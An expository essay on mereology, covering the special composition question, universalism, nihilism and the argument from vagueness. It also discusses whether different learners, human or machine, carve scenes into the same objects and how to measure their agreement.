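# Which collections of things are objects, and whether different learners should pick out the same ones

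## The question of what makes many things one object

Metaphysicians who study material objects want to know when several things make up one further thing. Their stock example is a dog standing beside a tree. Nearly everyone counting the objects there will say two, or will go on to list the parts of each, such as a tail, a trunk and some branches. Hardly anyone adds another large object, partly furry and partly wooden, with the dog and the tree as its parts. Philosophers call this supposed object a trog, and some think it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) describes a trog as a dog and a tree trunk, and *Counterexamples and Commonsense* (2020) describes it as trees and frogs, but the choice of parts doesn't affect the question.

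The usual count may stop at two because there is no trog to count, or because there is one and people pass over it, having no use for it and never having been taught to look for it. Philosophers with permissive views, who accept many objects that common sense does not, favour the second explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the trog was there all along and that human conventions settle only which objects get "selected for attention". A claim about which objects exist is easy to confuse with a claim about which ones people notice, and a few technical terms help to distinguish them.

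### Parts, wholes and a blank to fill

In everyday English, the tail is part of the dog, but the dog is not part of itself. Philosophers who work on mereology, the study of parts and wholes, usually use "part" more broadly, so that everything counts as a part of itself, and keep "proper part" for the everyday notion. Markosian (1998), in *Brutal Composition*, counts x as a proper part of y when x is a part of y but y is not a part of x. Korman and Carmichael (2016), in *Composition*, describe the broader sense as a mere convenience that longer formulations in ordinary terms could replace. Most writers also hold that a part of a part is a part of the whole. If the claw is part of the paw and the paw is part of the dog, then the claw is part of the dog.

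Two things overlap when they have a part in common. The dog's head and the dog's left half overlap, since the left ear belongs to both. A simple is a thing with no proper parts. Markosian assumes only that simples exist, not what they are like, which is enough for most purposes.

The central definition uses all of this. Some things, "the xs" for short, compose y when

1. each of the xs is a part of y,
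2. no two of the xs overlap, and
3. every part of y overlaps at least one of the xs.

The whole, y, is then the fusion, or sum, of the xs. The last condition ensures that nothing is missing. The dog's head and legs do not compose the dog, because the tail is part of the dog and overlaps none of them. The ban on overlap prevents double counting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* gives the example of a pearl necklace. The pearls compose the necklace, and so do the atoms of the pearls, but the pearls and the atoms together do not, since each pearl overlaps its own atoms. A single whole can therefore have many sets of things that compose it.

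Usage varies. The Stanford entry drops the ban on overlap, and Korman and Carmichael warn that some writers reserve "fusion" for a whole that has all its parts necessarily. In that sense, a table is very plausibly not a fusion, since it could have had a different leg.

If there is a trog, then the dog and the tree compose it. Both are parts of it, they do not overlap, and every part of it overlaps the dog or the tree, even a scattered part such as the tail together with the lowest branch. The definition specifies what a thing would have to be like to be a trog, but not whether any such thing exists.

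The best-known attempt to frame the missing question is due to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*. He put it as a practical problem. Suppose you are omnipotent and have some material objects at your disposal, no two of which overlap. What would you have to do to get them to compose something? He named this the special composition question. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* list a 1981 paper by Hestevold as a precursor.) An answer fills the blank in a sentence like this one:

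> For any material things, the xs, there is something that the xs compose if and only if ______.

Because of the "if and only if", whatever fills the blank must be true whenever the xs compose something and false whenever they do not. Markosian also puts "necessarily" at the front, so an answer must cover every possible case, not just actual ones. He excludes any filling that merely means the same as the words before the blank, which rules out repeating the definition of composition. Van Inwagen is stricter and allows no talk of parts, wholes or overlap in the filling.

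Even a perfect answer to the special composition question would state only when composition occurs, not what composition is. Van Inwagen compares it with the rule that a number has a reciprocal if and only if it is not zero, which someone could memorize without knowing what a reciprocal is. He calls the question of what composition is the general composition question and thinks it is immensely harder. Markosian doubts that anyone can answer it, because "part", "whole" and "compose" seem definable only in terms of one another.

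Universalists hold that any things whatever compose an object, nihilists that no two or more things ever do, and restrictivists that some do and some don't, while conventionalists hold that the matter depends on concepts, responses or practices. These views differ greatly on how many objects there are. Take six blocks, and suppose that no block has proper parts and that any given blocks compose at most one thing. Each block is either in a collection or out of it, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 collections, or 63 without the empty one. For n blocks the number is 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. Six of the 63 are single blocks, so a universalist will count 57 composite objects and a nihilist none. If blocks composed something only when they touched, an answer that van Inwagen considers and rejects, the total would depend on the layout. He draws six blocks, some touching and some not, and on the same suppositions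 gets a total of exactly seven.

These totals don't specify what kinds of things the wholes are. Korman and Carmichael point out that universalism guarantees a whole wherever things are arranged like the parts of a nose, but a universalist can still deny that the whole is a nose.

### Composition, persistence and selection

Markosian states the special composition question without mentioning time. He sets aside the question of when some things compose something at a given moment, and also the question of when some things at one time and some things at another compose the same object. Answering the first question for every moment would not settle the second. In van Inwagen's example, certain atoms in a certain arrangement compose a cat, and much later the same atoms might come together in exactly the same arrangement and compose a different cat. So someone could know, for each moment, whether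 those atoms compose something and still not know how many cats there have been.

What settles such cases, if anything does, is the persistence conditions of cats, meaning the changes that a cat can and cannot survive. People can disagree about these while agreeing about what is in the room. Someone who believes that an ordinary object cannot survive the loss of any part at all may still accept exactly the tables and dogs that everyone else accepts, as the Stanford entry observes; she will only think that they last a much shorter time. (Whether a statue and the lump of bronze it consists of are one thing or two is a neighbouring puzzle, and persistence is at the heart of it, because the lump can survive melting and the statue cannot.)

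Another question is which things a learner singles out. A learner here is anything that comes to divide up a scene through experience or training, such as a child, a crow or a piece of software. Its carving is the set of objects it singles out, with their boundaries and their identities over time. This question belongs to psychology or engineering, although the subject matter overlaps with the philosopher's. *Object persistence in philosophy and psychology* (2007) contrasts philosophers, who analyse the criteria for an object's persistence, with psychologists, who study the mechanisms that lead people to experience persisting objects. Themes common to both fields include continuous paths through space and time and survival through a change of properties.

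A person can single something out as one object without believing that it is one. Some psychologists explain how people track moving things by positing object indexes, which are something like mental pointers that stay with a thing as it moves. The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Expectations and the Developmental Origins of Knowledge of Objects* (2015) describes a patterned square that goes behind a barrier and a plain black ring that later comes out. A viewer probably does not believe that the square and the ring are one object, but the same index may still point to both, since an index can point to a series of places without her believing that one object travelled through them. The objects she tracks may therefore differ from the objects she believes are there, and experimenters have to be clear about which they are measuring.

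The answer to the special composition question does not by itself predict what learners will single out. If universalism is true, the trog exists, but so do the dog, the tree, and the fusion of the dog's left ear with the highest leaf, and universalism gives no reason to attend to one rather than another. If nihilism is true, there are only simples, but some are still arranged in the manner of a dog, and a creature can respond to that arrangement as a unit, for example by fleeing from it, even though the simples compose nothing.

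Restrictivism doesn't settle which objects learners will pick out either. If there is a dog and a tree but no trog composed of the two, learners will find the dog and the tree only if they are good at finding what exists. A tracking program that had only ever seen the dog tied to the tree could easily treat the pair as a single unit, even though the pair composed nothing. Conventionalism also leaves this open, because even if concepts fix which objects there are, we still need to know which concepts a given learner will have.

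To predict which objects a learner will single out, universalism needs a selection premise, a claim about what makes a learner single out some objects rather than others. If learners single out wholes whose parts move together, then every learner that watches dogs run will single out dogs. If they instead single out whatever their upbringing rewards, then a learner brought up on trogs will single out trogs. These predictions conflict even though both arguments assume universalism, so the difference comes from the selection premise. A nihilist can use either premise too, replacing "dog" with "simples arranged in the manner of a dog", and make the same prediction as the universalist.

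Universalism and nihilism are also both consistent with two very different learners dividing the scene in the same way. Such agreement would support one view over the other only if there were a reason to think that what exists affects what learners select. A restrictivist may well have such a reason, perhaps that perception is sensitive to which wholes really exist. But that is itself a selection premise and needs its own argument.

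*Thing and Object* draws the distinction between "things", which are simples and their fusions, and "objects". Objects are, roughly, whatever folk belief or the best science posits, such as dogs, toasters and beetles, or electrons and genes. The paper's further claims, such as that objects have no parts in the mereologist's sense, are much more contentious than the distinction itself. But anyone who accepts the distinction already has reason not to infer a list of objects from a theory of things.

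### When two carvings agree

Two learners can agree or disagree about three things: where an object's boundaries are (what belongs to the dog), how many objects there are, and whether an object is the same one over time (whether this dog is the one from a minute ago).

Convergence, meaning agreement between learners that differ in design, senses or training, can be good in one respect and poor in another. Two learners might each count two things, although one divides a dog from a tree and the other divides the dog's head from everything else. Learners may also agree on boundaries and count at every instant but disagree about which objects are the same over time. If the dog walks behind the trunk and comes out on the far side, one learner may see the same dog again and the other a second dog.

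This matters when one party asks another to protect something, because the request presupposes that both pick out the same thing, with roughly the same edges and roughly the same idea of what would end it. A landowner might tell a contractor, or a machine, to protect an old oak. If the contractor thinks the oak stops at the soil, he can dig a trench through its roots and believe he has followed the instruction. If he counts shoots from a stump as the same tree, he can fell the oak and believe he has kept it alive. In both cases he has heard the instruction correctly and acted in good faith.

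A small example shows how one might measure agreement about boundaries. If we cut a photograph of the scene into six patches, with the dog in patches 1 to 3 and the tree in patches 4 to 6, there are 63 non-empty collections of patches, just as there are for six blocks. There are also 203 ways to sort the patches into groups so that each patch is in exactly one group: 1 with one group, 31 with two, 90 with three, 65 with four, 15 with five and 1 with six.

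Learner A sorts the patches as {1,2,3},{4,5,6}. Learner B sorts them as {1,2},{3},{4,5,6}, perhaps because patch 3 shows the tail and B takes the tail for a separate thing. The six patches make 15 pairs, and the learners agree on a pair if both group its two patches together or both keep them apart. Both group four pairs together (1 with 2, and each pair among 4, 5 and 6) and keep nine apart. They disagree only about whether 3 goes with 1 and with 2, so they agree on 13 of 15 pairs, or about 0.87. Statisticians call this share the Rand index.

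The figure somewhat overstates how well B agrees with A. Nine of the 13 agreements are about keeping patches apart, and a learner that left all six patches ungrouped would also earn those nine and score 0.6 against A. A learner can also find the same number of things as A and still score lower than B. One with {1,2},{3,4,5,6} finds two things, as A does, but agrees with A on only 10 pairs and scores about 0.67, whereas B finds three things and scores higher. The measure doesn't account for time either, though one could pool the patches from successive frames, so that grouping a patch from one frame with a patch from the next amounts to treating them as the same thing.

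More seriously, the measure ignores parts nested in wholes. Suppose that B singles out the tail and also the whole dog, tail included. Then B has noticed more than A but does not really disagree with A about the dog. A sorting cannot record this, because it puts patch 3 in only one group. The remedy is to list which of the 63 collections each learner singles out and compare the lists. B's list would then be {1,2}, {3}, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, which contains everything on A's. There are 2<sup>63</sup> possible lists, about nine billion billion, compared with 203 sortings. But the original puzzle cannot be stated without lists, because no sorting can describe a learner that singles out the dog, the tree and also the trog. Patch 1 would have to belong to both the dog and the trog.

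## Universalism: any things whatever make up an object

Universalists accept the trog as well as the dog and the tree. They also accept an object composed of your nose and the Eiffel Tower, an example from Korman's *The Argument from Vagueness* (2010). In *Restricted Composition* (2008), Markosian is surprised that a great many philosophers think two quarks compose something when one is near the tip of your nose and the other is near the centre of Alpha Centauri. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls universalism the default view among people who work on the question, but says nihilism has recently gained ground. Korman attributes much of universalism's popularity to a single argument.

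### The argument from vagueness

David Lewis published the argument in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He began with the wholes that people readily accept, whose parts lie next to each other, stick together, act jointly, and contrast with their surroundings more than with one another. These features all come in degrees, so a rule for when things make up a whole would be vague if it matched our judgements. In some cases it would then be vague whether a whole existed at all.

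Lewis thought that no restriction on which things have a fusion could be vague, because he took vagueness to be indecision about what our words mean. He held that it is vague where the Australian outback begins only because the name could apply to many precise regions and "nobody has been fool enough to try to enforce a choice". But we can ask whether some things have a fusion using only words like "some", "not", "identical" and "part", and Lewis could not see what was left to decide about their meanings. Any restriction would therefore have to be precise, and since a precise one would not match the judgements that made anyone want a restriction, he concluded that there is none.

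Theodore Sider, who was then a universalist, quotes this passage at length in *Four Dimensionalism* (1997) and finds a gap in it. Lewis assumes that if composition doesn't always occur, there must be a rule stating when it does. Perhaps there is no rule, or none short enough for a human being to write down. Sider's version, which he repeated in a book of 2001, needs only a series of cases. One of his series starts with the particles of a living body and ends after the cremation, with the molecules scattered across the Milky Way. Each case differs only minutely from the next in how close the particles are, how they affect one another, and whatever else might matter. Korman has a tamer series, the moment-by-moment assembly of a hammer from a handle and a head. The argument then runs:

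1. If some collections compose something and others do not, a gradual series can link a case of composition to a case without it.
2. No gradual series contains a sharp cut-off, meaning two neighbouring cases such that composition definitely occurs in one and definitely does not occur in the other.
3. In every case, composition either definitely occurs or definitely does not.

If composition is restricted, there is a series of cases with composition at one end and none at the other. If composition definitely occurs or definitely does not occur in each case, then somewhere in the series a case where it occurs must be next to a case where it doesn't. The second premise rules out such a cut-off.

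Few people dispute the claim about series. Sider notes that no gradual series runs from finitely many things to infinitely many, but it would be odd to think that composition starts or stops at that boundary. He supports the claim about cut-offs by pointing out that we can make neighbouring cases as alike as we please by adding more cases between them. Anyone who believed in a cut-off would have to say that certain particles compose something but would have composed nothing if one of them had been 0.0000001 nanometres to the side.

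The claim that composition is always definite carries most of the weight, and Sider defends it by counting. Suppose, as Korman does for simplicity, that the handle and the head have no proper parts and that there is no other matter in the universe. If they compose a hammer, there are three concrete things, and otherwise there are two. So if it is vague whether they compose anything, it is vague how many concrete things there are. But a short sentence of logic states that there are exactly two:

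> ∃x∃y[Cx & Cy & x ≠ y & ∀z(Cz → (z = x ∨ z = y))]

In words, there is a concrete thing x and a different concrete thing y, and every concrete thing is one or the other. Sider counts a thing as concrete if it is not a set, a number, a property, a possible world or anything else of that sort. Without this restriction, any sentence that gave a finite total would be false, because there are infinitely many numbers. The rest of the sentence is logical vocabulary. If none of that is vague, the sentence is definitely true or definitely false, so the number of concrete things is never vague.

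This is why Sider insists that his argument is not "just another Sorites", the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Some men may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, but this does not affect how many men there are. Sider also allows that it may be vague whether a certain fusion is a person, or which molecules someone means by "the ones near my body". He denies only that it can be vague whether some given things have a fusion.

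### Always, or never

So far the argument rules out only the view that some collections of things make up an object and others don't, which nihilists also reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the conclusion as "composition either always occurs or never occurs". To reach universalism, we need the further premise that composition occurs at least once.

Lewis never stated the premise that composition sometimes occurs, and the Internet Encyclopedia suggests that he thought it too obvious to mention, since he existed and had parts. But someone who accepts trogs has already rejected many ordinary judgements about composition, so it is fair to ask why they should keep this one. Sider's objection to nihilism was different. Nihilists usually translate talk of tables into talk of simples, but he pointed out that matter might divide for ever, in which case there would be no simples.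 (He has since become a nihilist himself.) Someone could reasonably be more confident that people have parts than that there are no trogs, but that confidence has to come from outside the argument from vagueness, which does not favour "always" over "never".

### Three ways of resisting

Markosian accepts sharp cut-offs. He holds that facts about composition are brute, meaning that no other facts explain them, so if someone asks why composition starts at one point rather than a hair's breadth later, he can "just shrug", as the Internet Encyclopedia quotes him. The obvious objection is that he wants to preserve common sense, and it is also common sense that there are reasons why things compose a tower. The Encyclopedia goes further and claims that, if composition is brute, the girders of the Eiffel Tower would still compose something after we had fired them into space. That doesn't follow,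 because a fact can lack an explanation and still change whenever the arrangement of the girders changes. Sider himself distinguishes the view that composition is independent of all facts like the girders' arrangement from the milder view that no statable rule connects composition to them.

Cut-offs need not be brute, either. Someone might hold that only conscious beings are composite and that consciousness is never a borderline matter. Each cut-off would then fall where a new conscious being appears, and its appearance would explain the cut-off. This view won't help anyone who thinks hammers are composite objects, since hammers aren't conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Trenton Merricks among the defenders of this kind of strategy, and in *Composition and Vagueness* (2005) he criticizes the step from restricted composition to vague composition. Sider concedes that philosophers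 who think a man stops being bald at an exact but unknown number of hairs may also accept a cut-off for composition.

Carmichael (2011), in *Vague Composition Without Vague Existence*, accepts Lewis's theory of vagueness but still resists his argument. He imagines some simples that are almost, but not quite, unified enough to make up a cloud. He denies Lewis's assumption that whether there is anything there besides the simples depends on whether they compose something. He says there is definitely a further object, a "proto-cloud" located where the simples are, and the only vague matter is whether the simples are parts of it. Likewise, there would be a proto-hammer while the hammer was being assembled, so the count would definitely be three.

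Some cases do work like this. Korman describes a cat, Tibbles, with a billion definite parts and one borderline part. It is vague whether the billion definite parts on their own compose Tibbles, but there are exactly a billion and two things: the billion, the borderline part and the cat. Carmichael extends the idea to objects that have no definite proper parts at all, which is much harder to picture. He therefore has to distinguish being located inside an object's region from being part of it.

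He also has to say when a proto-cloud begins to exist, and his answer relies on repeating the word "definitely". Your nose and the Eiffel Tower definitely compose nothing, definitely definitely compose nothing, and so on without end. Carmichael calls such a case super-definite and holds that there is a further object in every other case. He argues that the boundary of the super-definite cases is sharp. If a case is super-definite, every claim in the endless list is true. But each claim is followed by the same claim with one more "definitely" in front, so every claim is also definitely true, and the case is definitely super-definite. A philosopher with Lewis's sort of theory is thus committed to a sharp line somewhere in the series anyway, and Carmichael says that a proto-cloud begins to exist at that line. He adds, plausibly, that after four or five repetitions of "definitely" most of us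 lose any sense of whether a line would be sharp. Even so, on his view a minute movement of a simple can bring a new object into existence, which is what made cut-offs seem incredible. His better point is that Lewis can't object to the line without giving up the theory of vagueness that his own argument needs.

The remaining option is to accept that existence can be vague, as van Inwagen does according to *Composition and Vagueness*. He agrees that his own restriction on composition leads to vague composition, that vague composition leads to vague existence, and that indecision about words cannot explain vague existence. Lewis mocked the idea by asking what this thing could be that sort of exists and sort of doesn't. Korman thinks this objection fails because "it is vague whether there is a hammer" does not imply that there is something whose existence is vague. The vagueness also need not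 come from any one word in the sentence, just as no one word makes "Kripke is a kangaroo" false. This reply requires rejecting Lewis's theory of vagueness, since the disputed inference is valid on that theory, as Carmichael explains.

Korman explains why it is hard even to state one possible defense of the theory, which gives "there is" two candidate meanings, a broad one that includes the hammer and a narrow one that does not. If the broad meaning includes something that the narrow one omits, then there is such a thing, so the narrow meaning does not cover everything there is.

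Sider admitted in 1997 that he had "nothing substantive" to say in defence of the view that logic is never vague. He claimed to have shown only that anyone who accepts it must accept universalism. Kathrin Koslicki's *The Crooked Path from Vagueness to Four-Dimensionalism* (2003) attacks him on related grounds. In his reply, *Against Vague Existence* (2003), Sider takes her objection to be that his crucial premise is unsupported and that he had no right to assume it in that debate. He answers that the argument would still be of some interest if the premise were unsupported. *But What Kind of Thing is a 'Fusion'?* argues instead that Sider defines "concrete object" without reference to ordinary kinds such as hammers, so any arrangement of matter counts as a unit and the definition already assumes universalism. Sider's conditional conclusion seems about right. It is a serious problem for restrictivists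 who share Lewis's view of vagueness, but other restrictivists can reasonably wait for an argument that they should share it.

### What people leave out when they count

If any things whatever make up an object, then two large objects in a garden make up a third, yet nobody who counts two feels that she has missed one. Lewis replied that we usually speak about a limited range of things without saying so. A man who tells the police that a mugger took all his money doesn't mean to include his savings. Similarly, Lewis held, someone who lists the objects in a room leaves out the object made up of the right half of his left shoe, the Moon and the Queen's earrings. Lewis thought it sensible to ignore such an object, but held that it still exists.

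Korman objects that speakers who limit their talk in this way can recognise it when someone points it out. If a fussy policeman asks whether the mugger took every last penny, the victim will be annoyed but will understand the question and explain that he meant the money in his wallet. If the victim then says that the wallet held two banknotes, and the policeman asks about the object that the two notes compose, he will be baffled rather than reply that he wasn't counting such objects. Once he understands the question, he will probably say that there is no such object.

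This seems to be good evidence against Lewis's account of how people talk, but weaker evidence against universalism. A universalist can drop the account and say that people who deny the trog are mistaken, or that most have never had an opinion. *Counterexamples and Commonsense* leans towards the second reply. It argues that ordinary people have no prior beliefs about trogs, and that by the time they know enough about the debate to form one, "there are no trogs" is just the denial of what one side asserts. Markosian, though, thinks universalism's excess of objects is reason enough to reject it. How much his intuition should count depends on how strong the argument from vagueness is, because without that argument few people would have felt any pressure to believe in trogs.

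### Numbers of things

Comesaña (2008), in *Could there be exactly two things?*, points out that if universalism is true, there could not have been exactly two material things, because any two separate things would compose a third. Yet it seems that there could have been any number of material things. By the same count as for the six blocks, n simples give a total of 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 things, so the only possible totals up to a hundred are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63.

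The Internet Encyclopedia reports Comesaña's view that philosophers normally give such pre-theoretical judgements priority over general principles. It also gives the universalist's best reply: there could have been any number of simples, and this may be all we had in mind. Someone who imagines a world with two things in it probably imagines two marbles and doesn't ask about their fusion. Comesaña's argument will persuade people who were already uneasy about fusions, but probably few others.

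Some universalists deny that fusions add to the number of things in any sense that matters. Lewis wrote in 1991 that it would be "double counting to list the cats and then list their fusion". The boldest version of this idea is composition as identity, which Payton, in *Composition and plethological innocence*, states as the view that a whole is distinct from each of its parts but identical to all of them taken together. Donald Baxter's example is a shopper with a six-pack of orange juice at a checkout for six items or fewer. He and the cashier could reasonably count the pack as a single item or count the six drinks in it, but neither would add the two together and get seven.

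If composition as identity is right, universalism may seem to follow. Merricks, who accepts neither view, thinks it does, since it would be nonsensical to accept some things and then deny the existence of something that would just be those things. Ross Cameron replies that the theory implies only that some things compose a whole if and only if they are together identical to one thing. This leaves open whether the dog and the tree are together identical to any one thing, and someone who assumes that they are has assumed universalism. An older worry about composition as identity is that the bottles are six and the six-pack is one, although whatever is true of the bottles should be true of the six-pack if they are identical.

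If a whole is not identical to its parts taken together, it is hard to say exactly what double counting means, and hard to reconcile it with the argument from vagueness. Sider's defence of definite composition requires that adding the hammer to its handle and head raises the count from two to three. If listing all three is double counting, the total should still be two. A universalist can reply that Sider's sentence compares objects one at a time, and that the hammer is neither the handle nor the head. That seems correct, but it makes the hammer a third thing in the same sense that worried critics who thought universalism posited too many objects.

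Lewis had a less mysterious answer. He held that a theory should posit as few kinds of thing as it can, but that it doesn't matter how many things of each kind there are. Most of us already believe in composite objects, so trogs only add to the number of things of a kind we accept. Daniel Nolan disputes Lewis's principle, and a nihilist will point out that she does without composite objects altogether.

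### The tree and its fusion

In an example in the Internet Encyclopedia, adapted from van Inwagen, a tree called Spruce is assumed to be F, the fusion of certain simples. Lightning vaporises the tree and scatters the simples without destroying any. According to universalism, the scattered simples still compose something, so F survives. Spruce does not. F and Spruce were therefore never the same object, and it appears that trees are not among the fusions the universalist believes in.

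The Encyclopedia offers two replies. Perhaps F merely constituted Spruce, as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue, and stopped doing so when lightning struck. But constitution also comes and goes by degrees, so the puzzle about cut-offs returns. Alternatively, objects may have temporal parts as well as spatial ones. Spruce and F are then two objects extended in time that share a stretch, as two streets share a crossing. *Four Dimensionalism* argues for temporal parts with reasoning that parallels the argument from vagueness, so anyone convinced by that argument may already have reason to accept this reply.

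The example also assumes that the simples compose the same object before and after the strike. Universalism does not entail this, and the simples might compose first one object and then another, as the atoms did with van Inwagen's two cats. A universalist could say that Spruce was F, that F perished, and that the scattered simples now compose a new object. But if the simples drifted apart slowly, she would have to say when the new object replaced the old one, and she has already rejected sharp cut-offs in composition.

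### Two learners in a universalist's world

If universalism is true, the dog and the tree exist, and so do the trog and the fusion of the grass with the fence. One learner could single out the first two and another the last two, and neither would be wrong about what exists. A learner could still go wrong by denying that the other's objects exist, by seeing a dog where there is only fog, or by expecting the trog to run.

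Suppose one learner follows the dog behind the trunk and out the other side, while another takes itself to be following something that was the dog until noon and has been the tree since. For the second learner to have found a real object, there must be an object for every way of picking out things at successive times. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this view diachronic universalism and gives the example of a "klable", which is your kitchen table every morning and your living-room table every afternoon. Sider argued for this view too, but a universalist can reject it, because it goes beyond the claim that any things have a fusion at a given time.

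With so many objects available, agreement between learners needs an explanation. Two learners that picked at random from the nine billion billion possible lists for six blocks would almost never match. If very different learners did pick out the same few fusions, the cause might be how they were built or trained, or some fact that makes certain fusions better to single out than others (a few philosophers would say more natural).

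Lewis's list of what we look for in a whole could serve as a selection premise here. Things that stick together and act jointly may well be what most learners notice, and the list can be vague as an account of noticing because the number of objects no longer depends on it. Only experiments can show whether learners other than human adults respond to these features. Universalism does affect how one would correct a learner that had chosen differently. If a contractor protects only the part of an oak above the soil and digs through its roots, the landowner has to tell him which of the many overlapping things in her field she meant, because she can't say that the thing he protected doesn't exist.

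## Nihilism: there are no composite objects

The argument from vagueness supports "never" at least as well as "always", and nihilists choose "never". They hold that two or more things never compose anything, so the garden contains no trog, dog or tree, only simples, which are things without parts.

Sider (2013), in *Against Parthood*, makes nihilism sound less drastic with an example of three particles arranged in a triangle. He and his opponents agree about the particles' charges, masses and positions, but his opponents think there is also a fourth thing, with the three particles as its parts, and he doesn't. He compares denying this fourth thing to denying that a smirk exists in addition to the smirking face. It's easier to accept his view about the triangle than about a dog, so nihilists need to explain what people are doing when they talk about dogs.

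### Tables and simples arranged tablewise

Where other people say there is a table, nihilists say there are simples arranged tablewise. The phrase comes from van Inwagen, who makes an exception for living things. Merricks (2003), in *Précis of Objects and Persons*, explains that atoms are "arranged statuewise" if, roughly, they would compose a statue if there were statues. (By "atoms" he means whatever the microscopic objects turn out to be.) The same kind of paraphrase works for any kind of thing, so "The dog chased the cat" becomes a claim about simples arranged dogwise, others arranged catwise, and how they all moved.

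On Sider's account, ordinary speakers can be correct when they say there are chairs, even if nihilism is true. He imagines a god called Nihilo who creates only particles. Some of them are arranged as minions, who aren't intelligent enough to learn particle physics, so Nihilo teaches them an easier way to talk. They are to say "there is a chair" whenever some particles are arranged chairwise, and "there is a hydrogen atom" whenever an electron is bonded to a proton. Sider calls such a remark correct if Nihilo's conditions for making it are met, and he leaves open whether it is also true. A correct remark can be useful even if it isn't true, so a minion looking for a university will get there if another minion names the correct subway stop, whether or not there are any stops.

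Sider thinks we may be in the minions' position. "There are chairs" might be true in ordinary English, if English is tolerant enough. He would then be denying only that chairs exist in a more fundamental sense, the sense he thinks matters in ontology. Merricks, by contrast, holds that everyday beliefs about statues and chairs are false, though "nearly as good as true" for practical purposes.

Many philosophers reply that there are obviously tables. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a good answer from Cian Dorr, who imagines that all the plates in his kitchen dresser cease to exist while the molecules stay exactly as they are. Neither he nor his guests would notice. Seeing a table doesn't settle the matter, because the simples would cause the same experience whether or not they composed anything. Sider argues similarly that if the atomic theory of matter ruled out solid tables,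 someone who learned this shouldn't reject the theory because her kitchen table looks solid, even if the scientific case for it were rather weak. Once a theory explains why things would look the same either way, how they look no longer counts against it. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to believe the theory, so nihilists need separate arguments for their view.

### The baseball and the window

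Merricks's best-known argument concerns a baseball that shatters a window. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The baseball's atoms, working together, cause the window to shatter.
2. The baseball, if it exists, is irrelevant to whether they do.
3. The shattering is not overdetermined, meaning that it does not have two causes that would each have been enough without the other.
4. So the baseball, if it exists, does not cause the shattering.

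Merricks uses "irrelevant" to mean that the baseball is not one of the atoms, does not help them, does not make them act, and is not a link between them and the window. The same reasoning applies to everything else a baseball might do. But a baseball would surely do something if it existed, so he concludes that there are no baseballs.

According to the Encyclopedia, Amie Thomasson replies that overdetermination is objectionable only when the causes are separate and independent. If two bullets strike a prisoner at the same instant, and either would have killed him, the coincidence needs explaining. A baseball is not independent of its atoms, because nobody can throw it without throwing them. The Encyclopedia grants this but adds that the baseball is still a distinct object from its atoms (unless composition is identity), and leaves open how much we should worry about both having causal powers.

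Merricks gives a later version of the argument, in *Do Ordinary Objects Exist?*, that doesn't depend on the word "overdetermination". If two six-ounce gloves are on a scale, it reads twelve ounces, but this is no reason to believe in the pair as a further object, because the two gloves explain the reading. Similarly, if you and I carry a couch together, nobody should infer that a two-headed creature carried it. But each glove consists of a leather shell, a wool lining and some thread, and these explain everything the glove would do. The same goes for the shell and its parts, and so on. So the effects of a glove give us no good reason to believe in gloves. Merricks adds a version of Ockham's razor, on which we should deny that there are physical objects that could never do anything their parts, or other things, don't already do.

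To support the razor, he describes an object O, which heats the water in your kettle whenever your stove does and keeps the rain out whenever your roof does, yet shares no parts with either. Nobody would believe in O, largely because it would be astonishing for an unconnected object always to act whenever they do. It is not astonishing that a baseball goes wherever its atoms go, so Thomasson's reply works quite well against this comparison. The broken window still gives us no more reason to believe in a baseball than in atoms arranged baseballwise, but that falls short of a reason to think that there is no baseball.

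Merricks isn't a complete nihilist, because he exempts persons. He says that all his atoms except those in his left index finger don't compose a conscious being, because otherwise there would be two conscious beings in his chair. But if the finger were destroyed and the other atoms stayed as they were, they would compose him, and he would be conscious. He concludes that the arrangement of atoms doesn't settle whether they compose a conscious being, and argues from there that conscious beings cause things that their atoms don't. He expects the same to hold for dogs and dolphins. So Merricks can accept the dog in the garden but reject the tree and the trog.

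Dorr (2002), in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, points out that one can replace "baseball" with "human organism" throughout the argument. Merricks then has to show why the premise about irrelevance is true of baseballs and false of people. His answer depends on the claim about the finger. In *Replies*, Merricks (2003) accepts a strange consequence of that claim, that a world could match ours particle for particle and still contain an extra conscious being, made of all of one person's atoms except those in a finger. Anyone who finds this harder to believe than the existence of baseballs will want either to accept that baseballs exist or to deny that people exist as well.

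### A theory without "part"

Sider denies that there are any composite objects, including people. His argument concerns the number of undefined notions a theory uses, which philosophers call its ideology, rather than the number of objects it includes. He holds that, other things being equal, a theory of the fundamental nature of the world is more likely to be true if it uses fewer such notions. Physicists make their predictions from laws about particles, so those predictions would stay the same if we deleted the word "part" and all the laws about parts and wholes from our fundamental theory. Sider concludes that we should delete them and reject composite objects. Only a thorough nihilist can use this argument, since van Inwagen and Merricks accept some composite objects and so still need the word "part".

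Sider's best support for the principle comes from the physics of motion. On one version of Newton's theory, there is a fact about whether a thing is in the same absolute place as it was a minute ago. On another version there is no such fact, but there are still facts about which things are accelerating. Newton's laws of motion require only the facts about acceleration. Most philosophers of physics think that, if Newton's mechanics had been correct, it would have been more reasonable to believe the version without absolute places. They disagree about why. Sider's explanation is that this version uses one fewer notion and predicts just as much.

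A natural objection is that nihilists eliminate "part" only by adding "arranged tablewise", "arranged riverwise" and thousands of other phrases. Sider answers that these phrases don't belong to the fundamental theory, where simplicity counts. Smid's *‘Identity’ as a mereological term* raises a cleverer objection. A theory with parthood doesn't need a separate notion of identity, because it can define "x is identical with y" as "x is part of y and y is part of x". Sider had already considered this definition and replied that it makes the laws more complicated, since the laws of identity have to be rewritten and the laws of parthood are needed again. Brenner's *Mereology and Ideology* also defends the argument from simplicity.

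Many metaphysicians care about how few kinds of thing a theory includes but not about how few notions it uses. Finocchiaro (2020) argues that this position may be unstable, because a preference for fewer kinds entails a restricted preference for fewer notions. This argument helps Sider a little. But on his own account, simplicity matters only when choosing between theories that fit the evidence equally well, and people who count their own existence as evidence won't agree that nihilism fits it.

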